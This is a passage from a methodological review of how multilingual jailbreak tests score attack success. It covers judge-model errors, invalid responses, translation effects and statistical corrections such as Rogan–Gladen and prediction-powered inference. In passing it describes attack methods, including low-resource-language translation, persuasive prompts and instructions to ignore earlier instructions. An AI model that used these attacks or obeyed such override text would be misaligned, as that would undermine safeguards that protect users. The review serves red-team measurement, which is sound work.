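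The tested models are small, and two are old. A current model would understand more Zulu and probably refuse or comply more often. The study has no reference labels, so it cannot measure any method's error rate. The methods also handled the four translated responses differently. The keyword judge counted a success if any of the four lacked a refusal phrase, the classifier received one response that a separate scorer had picked, and the prompted judge kept its highest score. The study does not fully document which responses each method received. These problems make the columns harder to compare, but they do not explain the 2.7% success rate, because keeping the highest of four scores can only raise a success rate. The finding that persuasive prompts ranked first is less certain, because Qwen3 30B both wrote those prompts and scored the results.

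In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times in English with no attack, and counted a request as a success if any response was scored as one. The ASR was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the prompted judge. One author read the responses and estimated it at about 42%. The researchers call this estimate informal and subjective, but it suggests that all three methods overstated the ASR. This is expected with so many tries, because a single false alarm is enough to count a request as a success.

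### Keeping or dropping invalid responses

The Vicuna translations belong to a wider group of responses that many studies label "invalid". *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (February 2026) has its judge use this label when a response is not a natural sentence, is irrelevant, or shows that the model did not understand. Its comparison of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 on Llama 3 8B's responses to MultiJail prompts shows how much this label can matter.

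The two judges' counts of unsafe responses differed by at most eight in every language except Korean and Javanese. They differed more on invalid responses. GPT-4o labeled 305 responses invalid and Haiku labeled 199, mostly in Swahili and Javanese. A tester has to decide whether to keep invalid responses in the denominator of the attack success rate.

| Language and judge | Unsafe | Invalid | ASR, invalid kept | ASR, invalid dropped |
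|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, GPT-4o | 34 | 13 | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| Korean, Haiku | 49 | 2 | 15.6% | 15.7% |
| Javanese, GPT-4o | 33 | 139 | 9.9% | 16.8% |
| Javanese, Haiku | 46 | 111 | 13.7% | 20.5% |
| Swahili, GPT-4o | 129 | 94 | 41.5% | 59.4% |
| Swahili, Haiku | 133 | 71 | 42.2% | 54.5% |

The Javanese figures are approximate, because the published counts add up to 335 responses when there were only 315 prompts.

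With either judge, the model looks safer in Javanese than in Korean when invalid responses are kept, and less safe when they are dropped. In Swahili, the two judges' ASRs are less than a point apart when invalid responses are kept. When they are dropped, the gap grows to five points, and GPT-4o's ASR is higher even though it flagged fewer responses as unsafe. Dropping invalid responses makes the ASR depend on the "invalid" label, which the judges disagreed about most.

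Keeping invalid responses in the calculation gives the chance that a harmful request produces a harmful response from the model as it is now. Dropping them gives the chance that a meaningful response is harmful, which is closer to a measure of the model's safety training in that language.

Excluding responses that failed at the task can remove most of the difference in harmful-response rates between languages. In four small models that Nawal and colleagues tested, the average share of harmful responses fell from 64.3% with English requests to 52.7% with requests in four lower-resource languages. The estimated share of refusals stayed near 25%, but the share of failed responses rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Without those failures, the harmful shares would be roughly 70% and 68%, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from models doing the task badly.

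When a model produces fewer invalid responses, either its unsafe or its safe responses may increase. In the distillation study, fine-tuning on another model's refusals made Qwen3 8B produce fewer invalid responses in Swahili and Javanese, and its unsafe responses rose by about as much. The same fine-tuning halved Llama 3 8B's invalid responses in Javanese, but its safe responses increased.

Published studies handle these responses in incompatible ways. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) tells its judges to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* says it discarded invalid responses. However, its two prompt sets contain 200 and 520 prompts, and every rate it published is a whole multiple of 1/200 or 1/520, so the invalid responses apparently stayed in the denominator and lowered the ASR as safe ones would. When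 the same researchers trained a classifier to filter responses, they counted invalid ones as unsafe.

Whether language appears to affect attack success can depend on how outputs are scored. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. With single translated prompts, there was a statistically significant association between language and whether responses were harmful, harmless or unrelated (p < 0.001). Merging "unrelated" with "harmless" made the association non-significant (p = 0.089). The paper concludes that language affected whether the models made sense but not whether they caused harm. That may be too strong, because the test used only 47 prompts and harmful responses were rare. In longer conversations, where harmful responses were common, the effect of language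 remained significant after the two categories were merged.

### Matching totals can hide disagreement

The distillation study also compared GPT-4o with human labels on 300 responses, but reports only the totals for each label. People labelled 164 responses safe and 136 unsafe, while GPT-4o labelled 150 safe and 150 unsafe. The study describes this as high agreement.

The totals show only that GPT-4o made 14 more false alarms than misses. They would be the same if it made 14 false alarms and no misses (95% agreement) or 64 false alarms and 50 misses (62% agreement). Similarly, the close Swahili counts from GPT-4o and Haiku don't show how often the two judges agree, since the 129 and 133 unsafe labels need not refer to the same responses.

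The sample also had a higher share of responses that GPT-4o labelled unsafe (half, compared with 8% to 22% of all responses from the three fine-tuned models), so the net error in the sample may differ from that in the published ASRs. For low-resource languages, the human labellers read Google Translate's English versions, so translation errors could also have affected their labels.

### Scoring by rules instead of a judge model

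*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tests 12 models on a benchmark of 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. It scores every output with fixed rules instead of a judge model, so anyone who reruns the scoring on the same outputs should get the same result.

Most of the prompts require a reply in a set format with a decision (REFUSE, COMPLY or ABSTAIN) and a justification. A program reads the decision and treats malformed replies as ABSTAIN. The benchmark also has a free-text track, in which models answer normally and the program looks for refusal phrases in the relevant language and script. If it finds none, it records compliance. For openly harmful requests, a further check looks for listed unsafe terms and for a canary, a unique string that the researchers planted in the request.

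Phrase lists for each language let the program recognise a refusal in Tamil, but it still counts deflections as compliance.

Every model's reported jailbreak rate on the free-text track is between 93% and nearly 100%. These rates are weak evidence about safety because the tasks were harmless. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri took passages from Wikipedia and added adversarial instructions, such as telling the model to ignore earlier instructions or to use a particular output format. They counted any response without a refusal as a jailbreak. In one published example from the set-format track, the passage explains in Odia what a door is for, and a reply of COMPLY counts as a successful attack. A perfectly safe and helpful model would have a jailbreak rate of 100%. When the same kind of harmless task appears without adversarial instructions, the benchmark counts a refusal as an error.

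The free-text track also has 60 openly harmful requests, five per language. Only 12% to 21% of responses to these lacked a refusal phrase, which is much closer to an ordinary ASR. The choice of rule still matters, because 12% of GPT-4o's responses contained no refusal phrase but none contained a listed unsafe term or the canary. That 12% could be deflections or harmful answers that avoided the listed words.

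Rule-based scoring does not solve the problem of invalid responses either. In the set-format track, Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages, has an abstention rate of 85% and a jailbreak rate of 96%. Both figures can be right only if the jailbreak rate excludes abstentions. Including them would lower it to roughly 15%.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also rewrote prompts in Latin letters or alternated lines of native script and Latin letters. The average jailbreak rate was 75.5% in native script, 41.6% in romanised text and 48.8% with alternating lines. They interpret the drop as fewer successful attacks. Since the tasks were harmless, it could equally mean that the models understood romanised text less well or refused it unnecessarily. The experiment mixed scripts in the prompts and did not test how well the rules score mixed-language responses.

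The benchmark's human audit covered 600 responses, 50 per language, and had a reported Cohen's kappa of 0.68. The main text describes this as agreement between people and the automatic labels, but the appendix defines it as agreement between two annotators. The sample came from responses to harmless tasks, and a closer reading of 100 of them found no unsafe content. The audit can therefore show whether the rules detect refusals, but not whether they detect harmful content. Its figures for individual languages add little information because the researchers constrained them to match the overall results.

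### Translating responses before judging them

A tester can translate each response into English and use an English judge instead of writing rules for every language. Researchers have studied the errors of English judges most, and people who don't speak the original language can read the translations. The tester can also use an English list of refusal phrases, provided the translator renders refusals in the words on the list.

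Translation can also change the output being judged. It can make a garbled answer fluent or turn a usable answer into nonsense. If a response has an English disclaimer above a Telugu answer, the translation is entirely in English, so readers can't tell that the model switched languages. A translator that expects Hindi in Devanagari may mishandle romanised Hindi. Even a perfect translation would leave some problems unsolved, because an indirect refusal in Farsi, for example, would still lack an explicit "no" in English.

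Nawal and colleagues still provide the most direct comparison. Translation changed GPT-4o's verdicts most often for responses to Igbo requests, of which only 60% received the same verdict in the original and in two separate translations.

The study's main finding about response language still held when the answers were translated into English before scoring. Four commercial models gave harmful answers 50.3% of the time when they had to answer in English, and 57.4% when they had to answer in the language of the page they had retrieved. When GPT-4o scored English translations of the second group, the rate was 56.3%. GPT-5.5's scores for the untranslated answers also showed an increase, from 48.7% to 54.1%. Many individual labels can change without much effect on the average. But most of the increase came from Chinese and Hindi, so these results are less reassuring about Igbo.

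The test of translated responses also provides little evidence about mixed-language text. Nawal and colleagues kept only responses that an automatic language identifier assigned to the target language, which would have removed those written mainly in English. They also split long responses into pieces before the first system translated them, so a warning and the advice it referred to could have been translated separately.

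*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found the same weakness outside jailbreak testing. A judge rated how far responses supported restricting rights, both in the original language and in English translation. The two sets of ratings were close in well-resourced languages, but in Zulu, a low-resource language, the ratings of the English translations were more extreme and more favourable to restrictions. Translation may have removed qualifications from the Zulu responses, and a similar loss could explain why GPT-4o tended to find more harm in translated Igbo.

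Some developers choose a scoring method separately for each language. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, covers safety tests in nine languages. The developers translated responses before judging only in the languages where this worked better on a development set. This should reduce errors within each language. The report presents its scores as directly comparable because every language had the same prompts, but a gap between two languages could come partly from the different scoring methods.

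Marx and Dunaiski relied on translation into English for their automated evaluation and acknowledge that it may have distorted meaning. They also say they labelled all responses by hand, so the role of translation is unclear, and they did not compare judging translations with judging the originals. This uncertainty affects one of their main findings, that isiXhosa and isiZulu had lower rates of harm but more gibberish. When they translated their prompts out of English and back, more of the wording survived in Afrikaans (a BLEU score of 0.67, where BLEU measures word overlap from 0 to 1) than in isiXhosa (0.48). If translation degraded the responses in the same way, some of the gibberish may have come from the translator and not the model.

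They then asked native speakers to correct the opening prompts, continue the conversations themselves and label the results. The harmful rate rose from 46% to 58% in isiXhosa and from 49% to 62% in isiZulu, which they attribute to better translation. But it also rose by 15 points in English, where no translation was needed, so people's freedom to adapt the conversation probably explains part of the increase. The native speakers also labelled their own conversations in their own language, so the prompts, the attack and the scorer all changed together, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

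## Measuring and correcting judge error for each language

Researchers often use a judge in many languages after checking it in only a few. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Of 650 papers that mentioned language models as judges, only 33 used one to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, two checked only its consistency, and eight did not check it.

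The 23 papers that checked their judges did not always check every language. One built a judge of dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Of the eight papers with no check, three judged text in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yorùbá. Only four of the 33 papers concerned safety or toxicity, so the survey is better evidence of general practice in the field than of how people run jailbreak tests.

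The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends the stricter practice of validating a judge separately for each language and cultural context before relying on it. The July brief, from an industry body of leading AI developers, concerns tests related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also recommends breaking results down by language, dialect or script, type of harm, attack method and disagreement between annotators. It gives no guidance on how many labels this takes or on how to correct the results when a judge makes errors.

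### Building a calibration set

The tester first defines a successful attack and gives the annotators and the judge the same definition. Otherwise some of the measured error will come from differing definitions, as may have happened in *IndicSafe*, where only the annotators had a rule for borderline cases. The definition also determines what the annotators label. If a request counts as a success when the judge flags any of ten responses, they need to label all ten, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are then measured on sets of ten responses.

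Next, the tester sorts the responses by language and verdict and draws a random sample from each group. The language should be that of the response, since a model may answer a Telugu prompt in English. Romanised text and mixed-language responses each need their own group, and the mixed-language group should preferably be split into mixtures with and without English. Sorting by verdict helps when attacks rarely succeed, because if the true ASR is 5%, a random sample of 200 responses will contain only about ten harmful ones. The tester should also record each group's share of all responses, because later calculations depend on it.

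Native speakers should label the responses, and a mixed-language response needs someone who reads both languages well. For weapons and hacking, the Frontier Model Forum recommends combining native fluency with subject expertise. People with both are scarce, and export controls can restrict who may read the material.

Annotators should not see the judge's verdict or its reasoning. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an example from a different setting, an agent that takes food orders in English and Mandarin. Two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations with every trace of the judge's verdict removed. They agreed on 90%, but one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. A single annotator can therefore miss harm too, so two annotators should label at least part of a calibration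 set and then resolve their differences.

The annotators also need a label for deflected or unintelligible text. Without it, one annotator may call a garbled answer a refusal and another compliance. The tester can merge this label with "harmless" to calculate an ASR, but can't separate the two later if the annotators didn't. Lee and colleagues extend their correction to more than two labels, so a tester can also correct the shares of refusals and deflections.

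Finally, the tester estimates the judge's errors for each language and separately for mixed-language responses. Small groups give rough estimates. A measured sensitivity of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 100 harmful responses and about 16 with 30. (Margins of error here and below are for 95% confidence.) If only a tenth of a language's responses are mixed, the tester has to oversample them to get enough for a usable estimate.

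### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The misclassification equation given earlier predicts the measured ASR from the true ASR and the judge's error rates. Collecting the terms that contain the true ASR gives

measured ASR = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true ASR + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides and dividing by the factor in front of the true ASR gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

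corrected ASR = (measured ASR + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction divides by Youden's J, which must be above zero for the correction to make sense. A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% can occur by chance in a small sample, but it can also mean that the judge's error rates were measured on responses unlike those in the test.

The corrected figure is less certain than the measured one because the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity as well. An error in the measured ASR changes the corrected ASR by 1/J times as much. An error in specificity changes it by (1 − corrected ASR)/J times as much, and an error in sensitivity by corrected ASR/J times as much, in the opposite direction. Each of the three estimates is a proportion, whose variance is the proportion times one minus the proportion, divided by the number of responses. Squaring the multipliers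 and adding the three contributions gives the approximate variance that Lee and colleagues use:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the measured ASR from n responses, θ is the corrected ASR, q₀ is the specificity estimated from m₀ harmless responses, and q₁ is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ harmful ones. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the formula by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set.

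They checked their method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. With a tenth of the votes as the calibration set, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits.

### A worked example in two languages

Suppose a judge flags 150 of 500 responses in English and 150 of 500 in a second language. In each language, the tester has 100 responses that people labelled harmful and 100 labelled harmless.

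| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ASR | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| J | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Corrected ASR | 28% | 33% |
| Margin of error | ± 6 points | ± 11 points |

A tester who ignored the judge's errors would report 30% with a margin of 4 points in both languages. The correction widens both margins and makes the model appear more vulnerable in the second language, by about 6 points. That difference has a margin of 12 points, so the test doesn't show in which language the model is more vulnerable.

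Even with unlimited responses, the margin would be about 4 points in English and 8 in the second language, because the error rates would still be estimated from 200 labels. To reduce these margins further, the tester needs more human labels or a better judge.

The split between harmful and harmless labels also matters. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten of each and then choosing the remaining labels so that

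harmless / harmful ≈ (1/measured ASR − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

In the example, this would narrow the margins by at most 0.2 points. It helps more when attacks rarely succeed. If the English judge flagged only 10% of responses, the rule would require about 180 harmless and 20 harmful labels, and the margin would fall from 5.4 to 4.5 points.

### Samples drawn by verdict

The error rates that a labelled sample provides depend on how the tester chose the responses.

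| How the tester chose responses | What the sample estimates directly |
|---|---|
| By human label | Sensitivity and specificity |
| By the judge's verdict | Precision, and the share of passed responses that are harmful |
| At random | All four |

If a sample is chosen by verdict, calculating sensitivity from its raw counts as if it were random gives the wrong result, because flagged responses are usually overrepresented. For example, in the *SpeechJBB* audit of responses to spoken prompts, many of them code-switched, Ceccatelli and colleagues chose 60 responses for each of the judge's three verdicts. Two annotators reviewed each response, giving 120 comparisons per verdict.

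People labelled 115 of the 360 audited responses as jailbroken, and the judge had flagged 97 of those, which suggests a sensitivity of 84%. The same calculation for the other audited responses suggests a specificity of 91%. But the judge's verdict was "refused" for 76% of all responses to harmful prompts and for only a third of the audited ones. Weighting each audited response by how common its verdict was among all responses to harmful prompts gives different results.

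| Judge's verdict | Share of all responses | People said jailbroken | Points added to true ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 76.2% | 2 of 120 | 1.3 |
| Deflected | 5.4% | 16 of 120 | 0.7 |
| Jailbroken | 18.4% | 97 of 120 | 14.8 |

The estimated true ASR is 16.8%, so the judge overstated it by about a tenth. The weighted sensitivity is 88% and the weighted specificity is 96%. Using the unweighted rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a corrected ASR of 12.0%, which is further from 16.8% than the uncorrected figure.

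The estimate also depends heavily on the two comparisons in which the judge recorded a refusal but a person saw a jailbreak. That row has only 60 different responses, so the true share of jailbreaks in it could easily be 5% instead of 1.7%. The true ASR would then be 19.4%, and the judge would have understated it. The audit would have been more informative about ASR if a larger share of its labels had covered apparent refusals, which are the largest group.

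This calculation is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of the judge's error, because the verdict shares cover all five languages, while the annotators labelled only English, German and Italian material, some of it from prompts with invented words. Ceccatelli and colleagues published the table of verdicts for all conditions combined, so readers can't use it to calculate a separate correction for German mixed with Italian, where agreement was lowest.

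Chen and colleagues give a general formula for samples like this, which weights each labelled response by the inverse of its chance of selection. A tester who oversamples mixed-language responses can use the same weights to calculate the overall ASR for a language.

### When multiplying by precision is enough

For a judge with two verdicts, the weighted calculation is

true ASR = measured ASR × precision + (1 − measured ASR) × share of passed responses that are harmful

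Using only the first part, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did, is enough when the tester wants a lower bound or when labels on passed responses show that the second part is small.

The second part can be large even when the first looks reassuring. In the worked example, the judge's precision is 88% in English and 78% in the second language. Multiplying by precision gives attack success rates of 26% and 23%, which makes the second language look slightly safer. But 2% of the passed responses are harmful in English and 14% in the second language. Adding these missed responses raises the rates to 28% and 33%.

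If annotators find no harm in a sample of 300 passed responses, the true share of harmful ones among passed responses could still be as high as about 1%, so the second part may not be negligible. An error that size hardly matters when the measured ASR is 30%, but when the measured ASR is 2%, the judge could be missing a third or more of the harmful responses.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The tester labels a random sample of responses from the test, calculates how much the judge overcounts harm in that sample, and subtracts this amount from the measured ASR:

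corrected ASR = measured ASR − (share flagged in sample − share harmful in sample)

If the tester in the worked example labels 200 random responses in the second language, on average about 67 will be harmful, and the judge will miss 20 of those and wrongly flag 13 harmless responses. The judge underestimates ASR by about 3 percentage points, so the corrected ASR is again 33%.

A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge more or less weight depending on how well its verdicts track the human labels. It takes the share of harmful responses in the labelled sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rate on the full test and its flag rate on the sample. If the verdicts barely track the labels, the fraction is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

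Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples whenever the labelled responses are a random sample and the judge is imperfect. The table applies the two papers' formulas to the worked example, with 500 responses labelled only by the judge and another 200 labelled by both the judge and people.

| Method | Margin in English | Margin in second language |
|---|---|---|
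| Rogan–Gladen, 100 harmful and 100 harmless | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, 200 random responses | 5.6 | 10.7 |
| Human labels only, 200 random responses | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| PPI, 200 random responses | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| PPI++, 200 random responses | 4.2 | 5.6 |

In the second language, using only the human labels gives a smaller margin than either Rogan–Gladen or basic PPI. PPI++ gives the smallest margin in both languages, but with the weaker judge it improves on human labels alone by less than a point.

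Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using the same number of human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to help. When both are 90%, it helps only if the true ASR is between 17% and 83%, and when both are 95%, only if it is between 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to help, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

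Weak judges also make Rogan–Gladen estimates very imprecise. Chen and colleagues corrected two judges' verdicts on Chatbot Arena using 41 to 49 human labels for each pair of models. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. The usual formula for human labels alone gives an interval about 25 points wide, so these judges added little or no precision.

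Unlike PPI, Rogan–Gladen allows the true ASR to differ between the calibration set and the test. If a tester applied PPI to the balanced calibration set in the worked example, the second language's corrected ASR would be 40% instead of 33%, because half of that set is harmful. PPI is therefore the better choice when the calibration set is a fresh random sample from the test, and Rogan–Gladen is better when the set is balanced or comes from an earlier test.

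### Reusing a calibration set for another language or model

Human labels are expensive, so a tester may want to measure the judge's error rates in English and use them for every language. In the worked example, this would give both languages a corrected ASR of 28%, which is 6 points too low for the second language. The gap grows as the judge flags more responses. If it flagged half of the responses in the second language, the corrected ASR would be 67% with that language's own error rates but 50% with the English rates.

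Sharing error rates also can't fix a comparison that points the wrong way. When both languages use the same rates, the false-positive terms cancel and

corrected gap = measured gap / J

Because J is at most 1, the correction keeps the direction of the gap and usually widens it. Suppose the true ASR is 50% in English and 60% in the second language. The measured rates would be 50% and 46%. Correcting both with the English error rates would give 50% and 45.6%, making the second language look even safer.

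This explains why correcting with shared error rates widened the gap between the wrongly ranked models in Fiedler's test on biology questions. Dividing the first judge's measured gap of 12.7 points by its J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers gives 33 points, which matches the corrected gap. PPI++ has the same problem because, as Fiedler shows, it becomes Rogan–Gladen when models share a calibration set.

Fiedler recommends comparing J between groups before using the same error rates for them, but warns that similar J values don't guarantee that this is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and chance could explain the differences in the judges' J values. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

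J can be the same in two languages even when the judge's error rates in them are very different. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 in one language, and a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 in another, so that J is 0.60 in both. If the true ASR in the second language is 30%, the judge will flag 28% of responses. Correcting that figure with the first language's error rates gives an estimated ASR of −3%. Testers should compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

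That comparison requires labels in both languages, so a tester can't reduce the labeling the first time. If the error rates are similar, it may be reasonable to use one set of rates for both languages in later tests with the same judge and models. A new model could change the error rates.

Separate calibration doesn't guarantee a usable answer either. On the biology questions, Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates gave an interval more than 100 points wide for the first judge. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points when the true gap was 4.8. When J is this low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the method with the most convenient result.

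### Judges of uncertain quality

A tester with few labels can at least calculate a range for the corrected ASR, which is more informative to publish than the measured ASR. If sensitivity is between 0.60 and 0.80 and specificity is between 0.85 and 0.95, a measured ASR of 30% corresponds to a corrected ASR of 23% to 45%, before allowing for random variation in the test itself.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds such ranges into the estimate. Its method finds the true failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that best fit both the human labels and the judge's verdicts. It keeps sensitivity and the false-positive rate within plausible limits, which it derives from the labelled data. For example, if the judge caught 14 of 20 harmful responses, the method would allow a sensitivity of roughly 57% to 79%. More labels narrow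 the limits.

The gains are modest. Mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, fell by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when Shen and colleagues grouped responses by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates for each group. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. A tester could treat languages and mixed-language responses as groups in the same way. But limits that exclude the judge's real error rate introduce bias, so using English limits for other languages would bring back the problem of shared calibration.

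### A judge that flags nothing

If a judge marks every response as safe, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity minus one, which is never above zero. The corrected ASR is therefore zero or negative, however much harm the model produced. PPI returns the share of harmful responses in the human-labelled sample, because the judge's identical verdicts add no information.

Zhang and colleagues encountered this with their ordering agent. Its automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Similarly, if a judge flags nothing in a language, the measured ASR of 0% is not evidence of safety unless people have labelled some of the responses it passed.

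The judge's scores or explanations may still reflect a problem that its verdict misses. In a later set of 220 conversations, a language model in the ordering agent's quality check noted suspected bugs in 125. None of these notes led to a failed verdict, because the verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. Before discarding a safety judge that flags nothing, a tester should look at its scores and explanations. If harmful responses still score higher than harmless ones, a lower threshold may make the judge usable in that language.

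### What an evaluation should report

The following list draws on recommendations from Fiedler, the Frontier Model Forum and the survey of multilingual judges, and on the problems described above.

- The definition of a successful attack, the number of tries per request, and the treatment of partial compliance and deflections.
- The judge's exact version, instructions and threshold, and whether it scored translations or the original responses.
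- The number of responses in each language and the shares labelled harmful, refused and deflected, with separate figures for mixed-language responses.
- The counts of human labels against judge verdicts for each of these groups, with an explanation of how the tester chose the sample and any weights.
- The annotators' languages and expertise, how often they agreed, and whether they could see the judge's verdicts.
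- Sensitivity and specificity for each group, with margins of error.
- The measured and corrected ASR, the correction method, and a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the judge.
- For any comparison between languages, the size of the gap with its own margin of error, and whether each language had its own calibration set.
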